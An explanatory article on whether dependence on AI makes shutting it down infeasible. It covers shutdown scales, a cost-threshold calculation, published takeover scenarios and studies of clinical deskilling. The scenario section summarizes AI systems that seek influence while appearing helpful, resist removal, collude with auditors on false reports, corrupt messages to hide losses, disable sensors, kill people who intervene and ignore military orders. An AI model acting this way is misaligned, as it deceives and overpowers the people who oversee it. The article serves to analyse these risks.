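# Whether deepening reliance on AI makes shutting it down infeasible

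## What switching off AI means and when it is feasible

Shutting down artificial intelligence (AI) means stopping an AI system, or a whole class of systems, from running. People often propose it as a simple answer to fears about dangerous AI, on the grounds that the systems run on computers and someone can always cut the power. Those who make the dependence argument agree that cutting the power will still work, but they worry that hospitals, banks, armies and governments will have handed so much of their work to AI, and kept so little to fall back on, that nobody with the authority to order a shutdown could accept the result.

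How strong the argument looks depends a good deal on which systems would be stopped and for how long. A shutdown can mean anything from taking a chatbot offline for an afternoon to halting every AI system in the world for ten years.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. A company trains a model by using many specialized chips (GPUs) to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the output is useful. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterward. A government trying to switch off AI will therefore find training much easier to locate than inference.

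### From one model to all of them

The smallest kind of shutdown takes one deployed model out of service. The company that runs the model stops processing requests to it, and customers can often move to an older version or a competitor's product.

A larger stop covers everything one company offers. The U.S. government brought about a partial stop of this kind on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored them in stages, finishing on July 1. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal scholar's study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, recounts the episode. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, later complained in an opinion piece that Washington had no option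 between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

A stop can also apply to a particular use of AI across companies. A government might forbid AI in choosing military targets or trading securities while still allowing the same models to be used for drafting letters. The European Union's AI Act attaches a duty to stop to the uses it classes as high-risk. An organization must suspend its own use of such a system if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk. Perez points out that the organization has no say in whether the system keeps running for anyone else.

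Halting frontier training is a broader measure still, although in the short run it may disrupt daily life less than a ban on one important use. Under the international regime Barnett describes, states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that undermines the limit, and let rivals verify all of these measures. Existing models would keep running, which would make the halt less disruptive and politically easier. At first, people would mostly lose improvements they had expected and investments that assumed those improvements. But letting existing models run depends on the judgment that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Once someone trains a model that is, states would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters.

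The widest shutdown stops all inference, and with it every benefit of running AI. Barnett treats it as a last resort for when states do not trust each other's monitoring. They would power off or disconnect their AI chips and let foreign inspectors check. It is also doubtful that this shutdown would work. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, come to about one terabyte, and nobody yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone. If dangerous weights have spread that far, states already lack the means to stop them, however little they depend on AI.

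The length of a shutdown matters at each of these scales. Anthropic's customers lost two models for less than three weeks. An arrangement that gets a hospital through three weeks may not last a year, though a year is also long enough to hire and train people.

### Technically possible and feasible shutdown

A shutdown is technically possible when someone has the physical and legal means to carry it out. Within one company, the physical part can be fast. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system covering the company's research workloads, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

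Elsewhere, the means of switching off AI are more scattered. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating software tools: the model, its connections to those tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Several firms may share control of these places. The program may try another tool if one firm cuts off the first, and instructions already issued may still take effect after the model's owner stops it. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

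Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked the legal authority for one, while cases involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. The 80% figure is weak evidence about emergencies, since a single deepfake rarely gives anyone reason to halt a whole system, but it does count against assuming that a working switch exists wherever one might be needed.

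The dependence argument assumes that AI can technically be switched off and concerns a stricter condition, feasibility. A shutdown is feasible when it is technically possible and those with authority could order it and keep it in place with consequences they would accept. If a government orders a stop but gives in to protests after four days, a longer stop was not feasible for it, even if engineers could have kept the systems off.

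Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), a failure-mode analysis that breaks possible routes to catastrophe into steps and examines the barrier that would have to fail at each. Discussing the off switch, they write that the ability to stop a system can coexist with "strong practical pressures to keep it running". An organization may keep its legal authority and physical access to the machines yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not regard this as inevitable, and say that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures make intervening easier. Their discussion is conceptual and gives no example of an organization to which this has happened.

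The same paper lists what practical intervention depends on. People must be able to locate the dangerous process, observe what it does, isolate its parts and find someone with effective authority to act, and these conditions determine whether a stop is technically possible. The other two factors, how far important functions depend on the system and how much independent fallback capacity exists, determine how disruptive a stop would be.

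American lawmakers have also treated the ability to shut AI down separately from the disruption a shutdown could cause. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut a system down. In writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Congress has not enacted the bill. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" and included a similar caution about infrastructure.

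The withdrawal cost of an AI system is what people lose when someone removes it, including the time they need to replace what it did. This cost depends heavily on fallbacks, which are people, skills or other systems that can take over the function. Reliance is regular use of AI for a function, with or without a fallback. Dependence is reliance without an adequate fallback available in the time that matters. A bank relies on AI if it screens payments with AI but keeps a trained team that can screen them by hand. It depends on AI if that team has left and would take a year to rebuild, while customers need their payments today.

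No current law requires the bank to keep the team. Perez finds that American continuity rules for health data, the power grid and banking cover emergency operations and recovery, but that none requires institutions to be able to deliver their services without AI. Perez proposes requiring them to be able to provide a minimum level of service without it, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain water supplies.

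The harm caused by switching off AI also depends on how it is done. Operators of a chemical plant shut it down in a fixed order rather than simply cutting the power, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Similarly, abruptly stopping AI in a hospital or on a power grid could cause harm that a phased shutdown would avoid.

### When a stop looks worth its cost

Suppose an official with authority over a set of AI systems wants to know whether stopping them is worthwhile. Let p be the probability of disaster if they keep running, L the loss the disaster would bring, r the share of the risk that the stop would remove, and C the withdrawal cost. If the official leaves the systems on, the expected loss is p × L. If the official stops them, a risk of p × (1 − r) × L remains, and the cost C is certain. The stop comes out ahead when

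p × L × r > C

Dividing both sides by L × r gives the threshold credence, the probability of disaster that a decision-maker must assign before a shutdown looks worth its cost:

threshold credence = C / (L × r)

If a disaster would cause a loss (L) of 100 units and a stop would remove half the risk (r = 0.5), then L × r is 50.

| Withdrawal cost (C) | Threshold credence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 20% |
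| 30 | 60% |
| 50 | 100% |
| 60 | No probability is high enough |

The disaster is equally bad in every row. When the harm from withdrawal is 1, an official who sees a one-in-fifty chance of disaster has reason to act. At 30, the official has reason to act only if they think disaster is more likely than not. At 60, stopping is not justified even if disaster is certain, because it would do more harm than it prevents.

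The scope of a stop affects r as well as C. A narrow stop has a low cost but may remove little of the risk. If one company halts its models while its rivals carry on, r might be 0.1 instead of 0.5. A cost of 1 then needs a credence of 10%, and a cost above 10 can't be justified even if disaster is certain. The size of L matters even more. Someone who thinks the disaster is human extinction may put L at 10,000, and then, with r at 0.5, a withdrawal cost of 60 needs a credence of only 1.2%. At that value of L, almost no economic cost is prohibitive. The cost would outweigh the benefit only if withdrawal itself threatened lives on a great scale, or if the people deciding gave extinction less weight.

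The formula leaves out much of what makes real decisions hard. It has a single C, as if one person bore all the costs of stopping. In practice, a company that stops loses revenue, its customers lose a service, and its rivals may gain from both. The people whom the stop protects may live in other countries or not yet be born. An official who answers to the customers will therefore estimate a larger C and a smaller L than someone weighing the effects on the whole world. The costs of stopping are also easier to see than the benefits. Barnett expects the most salient costs of restraint to grow as AI enters the economy, the military and daily life, but judges that the risks of carrying on would probably outweigh them. If that is right, a shutdown could benefit humanity overall and still not be feasible.

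The formula also doesn't specify who estimates p. Perez finds that even when a law sets a threshold for intervention, it often leaves the regulated firm to judge whether the danger has crossed it. In the June episode, the government pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. The two sides could have put their own estimates of p into the formula and reached opposite conclusions.

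The calculation also leaves out time. It treats the decision as a one-time choice, but an official can usually wait and learn more. Waiting is sensible if C stays constant. If C is rising, the official may later have better evidence but find that the threshold has risen by more than the evidence has strengthened.

### The dependence argument in five premises

The dependence argument is a claim about how these quantities move over the years:

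1. AI takes over functions that people cannot do without.
2. The fallbacks for those functions then disappear, so the withdrawal cost rises.
3. No company or country can afford to stop alone.
4. Convincing evidence of danger arrives only after the withdrawal cost has become prohibitive.
5. Nobody can bring the cost back down in the time that remains.

The conclusion is that shutting AI down stops being feasible while it is still technically possible. If the argument is sound, there is a point of no return after which a given actor with given means can no longer change the outcome. That point may pass without any visible event.

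The argument works only if all its premises hold. Societies that lost their fallbacks could still stop in time if a warning shot came early, meaning an AI incident alarming enough to change policy while leaving time to act. They could also stop late if they had time to rebuild what they had lost. The third premise rules out stopping alone but leaves open a joint stop, in which rivals halt together and none gains on the others. The obstacles to a joint stop are what everyone would lose by doing without AI entirely and the difficulty of reaching an agreement. None of the premises concerns what an AI system wants, so they could all hold for systems that do exactly as their operators ask, although the disaster that p measures would still need a cause.

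Whether shutdown is feasible could also depend on its scale. A country might be unable to give up all inference for a month but able to halt frontier training for ten years. Barnett, who focuses mainly on training, lists societal dependence among fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint. Barnett rates it "difficult" to reverse, and rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse.

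## Scenarios in which AI could be switched off and nobody does it

The worry that people might be unable to give up their machines is much older than AI. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Half in jest, Butler proposed that people destroy every machine before the machines came to rule them. If anyone objected that this was impossible, Butler wrote, the objection proved "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that did destroy its more advanced machines. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate cells, and a single Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface. The engineers who understood the whole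 Machine die, and each of their successors knows only a part of it. Nobody switches the Machine off, and when it breaks down, people have no other way to live.

A passage by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed people with mail bombs, comes closest to the dependence argument. Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in *Wired* in 2000. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make. People then can't turn the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide". If turning them off were literally suicidal, even a shutdown that removed all the risk would be worthwhile only if disaster were certain without it.

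Since 2019 several AI researchers have described in more detail how people might get into such a position. The steps in their scenarios fit together, but that doesn't show how likely the scenarios are. Vivid details make a scenario easier to believe, even though each one makes it less likely by adding something else that has to come true.

### When nobody can say what has gone wrong

In the first part of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning works best when success is easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good.

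Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. In his scenario, companies and governments direct AI systems toward measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profits or a fall in reported crime. For a while, people notice and correct stand-ins that go wrong. As the economy grows more complicated, they can no longer work out the corrections themselves, so they give that job to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. People gradually lose their influence over where society is heading, even though the measured results keep improving.

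Governments could still stop at this stage, and Christiano supposes that some do slow down. They "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", while the rest carry on. Voters sense that something is wrong and support reform movements, but the reforms mostly miss the cause. Educated people remain divided, partly because people really are getting richer and partly because the harm resembles familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. An official trying to estimate the probability of disaster would find respectable people on both sides, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

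Christiano later added that this period could be short. Technical progress might by then be so fast that only a year or so separates the last chance to act from a takeover by machines. A gradual loss of control may therefore take about as long as a sudden one.

### When AI systems gain ground by being useful

The second part of Christiano's essay adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Developers produce a model by trying enormous numbers of small variations and keeping those that perform well. If one of the resulting systems seeks influence, it will also perform well, because good work is an effective way to gain influence. When developers favor systems that seem honest and helpful, they give influence-seeking systems a reason to seem that way. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

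At first these systems gain influence by providing services that people want and policy advice that looks sensible, as the AI does in the later scenario *AI 2027*. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or an automated police system seizes resources to avoid being removed. People understand the danger in general terms but can't tell how large it is, and reducing it would be expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning shot. Christiano points out that if people are good at catching small failures, a medium-sized one might never happen.

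In Christiano's scenario, society eventually becomes unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. An influence-seeking system then has less reason to behave well, since it may do better after a collapse than under the existing rules. He expects the collapse to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption pushes others into conditions they weren't trained for, and frightened people make matters worse. Avoiding this would take a large, deliberate effort to reduce dependence on fragile machines, "which might itself be very expensive".

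Owners and governments could withdraw the systems at any time before that point, but they hold back because of the cost and their uncertainty about the danger. Afterward they may no longer be able to. In a quieter version of the ending, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces do not carry it out, at which point shutdown is technically impossible and no longer just infeasible.

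One reader of the essay objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would police one another and strengthen the safeguards against it. Society might not recover if every world leader staged a coup at the same time, the reader argued, but that doesn't make it likely. Another reader replied that a system might still gain more from a catastrophe than from following the rules. It might expect that people would otherwise take back their influence, that it could seize resources in the confusion, or that desperate people would hand it more power. The second reader added that the systems wouldn't need a firm pact, since many military commanders became warlords without one during China's Warlord Era.

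The two sides came closer to agreeing that the answer depends on how powerful each AI system is. If each has about as much power as a company does today, a group of them would struggle to cause a collapse while other systems opposed it. If each has as much power as a country, the group could do it fairly easily. The objection is therefore a reason to think a deliberate collapse is less likely, at least early on. It is a weaker reason to doubt an accidental collapse, in which systems fail together because they share a flaw or rely on one another. Society would have just as few fallbacks if the collapse were accidental.

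Another criticism was that Christiano never distinguishes shocks that society could recover from and shocks that it couldn't. It is unclear whether the AI systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. The reader who raised this became less confident in the scenario. Christiano's comments elsewhere partly answer the criticism. He counts control of the military as a central example of influence, and expects failure soon after it becomes possible, by easier means than winning an open war. But he doesn't say how much automation would make recovery impossible. The dependence argument needs an answer, because a society that survives a recoverable failure learns which fallbacks it lacks and may rebuild them.

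Some readers also expected AI to improve human reasoning, which would help people keep up with the systems they had built. In Christiano's next scenario, people have that help.

### When nobody can stop alone

In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), people handle AI competently. They have excellent AI tutors and stopped using carelessly trained systems long ago. AI runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, then designs new factories, robots, weapons and AI systems. Investors are afraid of missing out. American defense officials no longer know what a war would look like, but they want the boom to move as fast at home as in China, because falling even a few years behind could make the United States irrelevant.

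People soon find they can't evaluate a factory design or an investment plan on its merits, so they judge by results. This leads to embarrassing failures. AI financial advisers put their clients' savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and hide the loss by corrupting the messages coming out of it. After each failure, people add more cameras, audit the auditors and train the systems with heavy penalties for any fraud discovered later. These measures work, which gives people a reason to continue.

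By this stage many people are frightened, and they still understand enough to "shut the whole thing down". They could scrap the new factories, or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems produce good forecasts of what would follow if China didn't stop too. People are also moving into beautiful new homes, and nobody can point to any clear harm.

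At this stage, the harm from withdrawing would come mainly from the rival. The factories are new, and people remember how they lived before them, so both sides might well be able to stop together.

Shutting AI down becomes less feasible as the story goes on. Criminals can use untraceable drones, so every city needs automated defenses. Governments then agree on regulations, surveillance and treaties that make attacks traceable, and AI systems build and maintain all of it. Officials can tell the arrangements work because nobody is dying, but they don't understand how. Stopping AI would now also stop the systems that protect people from one another's machines.

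People also lose the ability to judge whether they should stop. At first, watchdogs can explain why a particular change is dangerous, and governments act on their warnings. But a model trained to find alarming stories will always find some, and eventually people can't tell which are true. In a factory investigation, one kind of AI auditor reports that all is well, while a more skeptical kind always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people can understand. Investigators who take the factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components whose purpose they can't work out.

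An official at this point has no usable estimate of the probability of disaster. Two governments that wanted to stop together would have no evidence to show each other or their voters. Neither better intentions nor a treaty on its own would help much. In the end the machines seize or disable the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while every report still shows things going well.

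Christiano thinks reality will probably be less extreme than this story. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. The story also covers only about three years of very rapid change, which he thinks is a bit fast, and a slower pace would give people more time to solve the problems. In discussing the 2019 essay, he said that in his median outcome people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

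### When the people who depend on AI would fight to keep it

Christiano posted that story after reading a similar one by Andrew Critch, another researcher on the dangers of AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021), Critch describes companies adopting management software so good that managers can hand over nearly all their work. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until they can operate together without outside input. Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people an abundance of goods at very low prices.

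Critch tells the story in three versions, which differ in who automates first. Managers automate first in one version and engineers in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their goals benefit society. Companies move to countries that ask fewer questions, and those countries boom. The stricter countries then relax their rules or become less important.

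In this third version, people ask their governments to shut down the production web and return to an economy run by people. The governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, "so no shutdown occurs". The courts are little help, because they judge antitrust cases by whether consumers benefit, and cheap goods suggest that they do. By the time everyone agrees that the companies endanger humanity, their facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies then use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

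In Critch's scenario, dependence itself prevents the shutdown. Governments consider ordering it but decide against it because of what their own people would lose and how those people would react. Critch states that governments find no other way, but he doesn't describe what they tried. An obvious option would be to rebuild suppliers run by people before closing the automated ones. The dependence argument rests largely on whether governments would have the time and money to do that.

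Critch doubts that shutting down a single company or system would help, since another could take over its role. He compares the situation to friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler soon hurries to catch up. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to leave it. Similarly, getting everyone to stop together could sometimes be easier than getting one to stop alone, even though more people have to agree. Critch would therefore work on reducing the competitive pressure on everyone as well as on making each system safe.

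### When people lose the power to insist on a stop

In the scenarios so far, somebody in authority would like to stop if the consequences were acceptable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how that could change. It argues that economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people reasonably well partly because they have needed people to function. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply because nobody else can do the work. AI could weaken both kinds of influence without any system trying to seize power.

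Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI does the work instead, wages shrink, and a smaller share of production goes to what people want. Firms that keep close human oversight lose out to firms that let AI make decisions faster. Kulveit and colleagues think people might still grow richer for a while, through investments or state benefits, even as their influence over the economy declined. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

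Culture has also depended on people to pass it on, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out. That limit weakens once AI systems write, select and increasingly consume much of culture. An ideology could then do far more damage to people without disappearing. People would have everyday reasons to let this happen. AI companions offer patience and affection that may be hard to find elsewhere, and as more of social life passes through AI, anyone who avoids it becomes more isolated.

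Governments have so far needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that troops will refuse an order or that the population will revolt. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. A government that taxed AI profits and automated its police would need its citizens even less, and it could predict and prevent protests. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice, draft laws and even their understanding of existing law.

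Damage can spread between these parts of society through the same connections that might let them correct each other, such as government regulation of companies and public pressure on governments. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same. Fixing the problem in one part may also move it to another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people will depend on it for their income while it no longer depends on them for revenue, which shifts economic power from them to the state.

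This is why Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence effectively irreversible. People would have to recover it through strikes, boycotts, votes and protests, which stop working in this scenario. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers. Rules that limit AI also reduce its benefits, and the larger the reduction, the more companies stand to gain by evading the rules. If only some countries accept such limits, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least power.

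History offers little evidence on that last step. Oil states are the nearest comparison, and even they need human officials and soldiers. The researchers write that the process "could" become irreversible, and they believe people can still intervene. They propose measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and strengthening democratic institutions, but they say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They quote Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI and die out as a result. That figure is Critch's personal judgment, and neither the production web story nor the paper derives it.

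Their account is mostly about influence in general rather than shutdown, but it adds a reason why a shutdown that the population could withstand might still not happen. A government funded by AI profits has its own motive to keep the systems running, and citizens who would gladly do without them have no way to make it turn the systems off.

### How the accounts differ

| Scenario | Is the AI misaligned? | Do people notice? | What blocks a stop? | Does anything visibly break? |
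|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals (2019) | Yes, it pursues stand-ins for what people want | Many sense a problem but never agree on it | States that brake fall behind, and no clear moment to act arrives | Perhaps nothing |
| Influence-seeking systems (2019) | Yes, it wants influence | Yes, but they can't tell how serious it is | The cost of reducing dependence, and later AI that ignores orders | Usually, in a cascade of failures |
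| Automated boom (2021) | Yes, it pursues good reports | Yes at first, but later they can't tell real warnings from false ones | Military rivalry, then a lack of evidence anyone can trust | No, the reports stay good to the end |
| Production web (2021) | Disputed | Yes, and eventually everyone does | The threat of civil war with the companies and those who depend on them | Only late, as vital resources run out |
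| Gradual disempowerment (2025) | Not necessarily | Perhaps, but they struggle to coordinate | Competition, and people's loss of leverage | Perhaps not for a long time |

Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether the AI in the production web is misaligned. Critch imagined an automated chief executive that follows its board's instructions. The board stops holding regular meetings to check the AI's decisions, because the meetings slow the company down and rivals have dropped theirs. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, and Critch saw their failure to agree to do so as the main problem. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board content while moving further from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment. He thought the story was dangerous only to the extent that the systems are misaligned.

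Another critic added that well-aligned AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that they were heading for extinction. The critic argued that these leaders could reach and enforce a deal because they are few and powerful, and that they have already avoided nuclear war. If that is right, the fourth premise of the dependence argument fails for aligned AI, because convincing evidence of danger would arrive in time. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole can drift even when each system does what its user asks, and that a leader who profits from the drift may ignore honest advice about it.

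In nearly all of these scenarios, people see some sign of trouble while they can still act. Publicizing the danger would therefore not be enough. People would also need evidence strong enough to settle the argument, and some way to act on it together.

The obstacles also differ in how much they involve dependence. In the first half of Christiano's essay, and early in the 2021 story, states keep going mainly because their rivals do. That supports the dependence argument's third premise, that nobody can stop alone without serious loss, but it is little evidence that fallbacks have been lost. A treaty that both sides could verify might be enough to make a stop feasible. It would help much less in Critch's production web, where people would still need food and goods after every country had agreed to stop, or in the situation Kaczynski described. Those two scenarios depend much more on the claim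 that people can't rebuild what AI has replaced.

Visible breakdowns would give officials an occasion to act, but in several of these stories nothing visibly breaks down until it is too late. Forster was less hopeful that people would act on such breakdowns. In *The Machine Stops*, the music develops strange gasping sounds, the bathwater begins to stink and, one night, beds fail to appear anywhere in the world. People complain about each defect, then get used to it or wait for the repair system to fix it. When the authorities admit that the repair system itself needs repair, the public responds with sympathy and agrees to be patient.

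## How use of AI becomes dependence: lost skills and lost fallbacks

The first two premises of the dependence argument are that AI takes over vital functions and that the fallbacks for those functions then disappear. The first can be true without the second. For example, a hospital could use AI to read scans and still be able to read them without it.

At first, a hospital's radiologists try the AI on a few scans a week. The hospital is using the AI at this stage, and switching it off would disrupt almost nothing. A year later, the AI checks every scan before a radiologist sees it and moves the urgent ones to the front of the queue. The hospital now relies on it. But the radiologists still read scans with the AI off one day a week, and there are enough of them to handle every urgent case without it. Removing the AI would make routine patients wait longer but would barely affect urgent ones.

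Another hospital nearby uses the same AI for the same work. This hospital hasn't replaced the radiologists who retired, and those who remain haven't read a scan unaided for years. Without the AI, the hospital could not read its urgent scans in time, so it depends on the AI. Measuring only how often the two hospitals use AI would show no difference between them.

A hospital can also depend on AI for one task and only rely on it for another. If the hospital could borrow radiologists from elsewhere within two weeks, they would arrive in time for routine screening scans but far too late for a patient with a suspected stroke.

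### How a fallback disappears

Radiologists who seldom read scans alone may get worse at it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as losing a skill through long disuse. Deskilling is in principle the easiest kind of harm to repair, because the person can go back to practicing.

Going back to practice doesn't help people who never learned the skill. Trainees tend to start with simple, routine cases, which are also the easiest to hand to AI. A hospital that stops taking on trainees may have excellent radiologists for years and still lose some of its ability to work without AI each time one retires. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in their own skills as AI makes those skills less valuable. But not all the early evidence on trainees points toward harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko,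 Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that training with AI was associated with better results in their later bowel examinations.

The hospital can lose equipment and routines too. It may cancel the older software that its radiologists used to sort and compare images. It may also redesign its work so that the AI's findings go straight into the systems that book operations and order drugs. A radiologist could then read a scan correctly but have no quick way to get the result to the people treating the patient.

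A fallback can become inadequate even if no one loses any skill. Suppose ten radiologists can read 100,000 scans a year unaided. With AI they read 250,000, and doctors order more scans because the results come back faster. If the hospital loses the AI, the ten can still read 100,000 scans a year as well as before, but the other 150,000 go unread. Regular practice without AI would not close that gap, so the hospital would need more radiologists or a way to decide which patients can do without a scan.

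Researchers have studied fading skills far more than cancelled software, redesigned work or growing volume, so the evidence covers only part of the second premise.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centers then used the AI on some days and not on others.

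The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterward, with the AI off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

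But other things besides the AI changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the spare capacity to treat patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra work could explain the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on human judgment and AI, lists further objections. For example, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

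With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, still below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. This adds to the doubt, because if they had lost only unaided skill, the AI should have made up for at least some of the loss. Busier clinics or different patients would have lowered the rate whether the AI was on or off. The gap between the two rates could also be chance.

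Somebody planning a shutdown would most want to know how doctors perform after AI is permanently removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

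| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The Norwegian team, including Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, suggests that the effect seen in the Polish study may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work.

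The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden any decline, and some of them did only a few procedures in the last phase. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors even while it was on, so it may never have taken over much of their work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

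If the whole fall in detection in Poland was real and due to AI, then with the AI removed, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than they did before it arrived. That is a serious harm to those patients, but the clinics kept working every day the AI was off. Their doctors still steered the camera, examined the bowel and removed growths themselves. People can't do without colonoscopy, but AI hadn't taken it over in either country, so neither study tests the first premise.

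### Experiments on learning with AI

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a statistics paper, defines deskilling by comparing how well people decide after AI help ends with how well they would have decided without ever having had it. Researchers can't observe both for the same person, so they assign people to groups at random.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compares three groups of high-school students practicing mathematics. One group used a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used an AI tutor with safeguards, which gave hints instead of answers, and the third had no AI. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that nearly a thousand students took part and that the AI sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each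 of three grades.

During practice, students with the ordinary version did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. Bastani and colleagues found that students had used the ordinary version as a crutch.

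These students were learning the material rather than forgetting a skill they once had, so the experiment is better evidence about trainees than about experienced staff. The loss of learning depended largely on whether the AI gave them answers, so schools and employers can limit that loss and still use AI.

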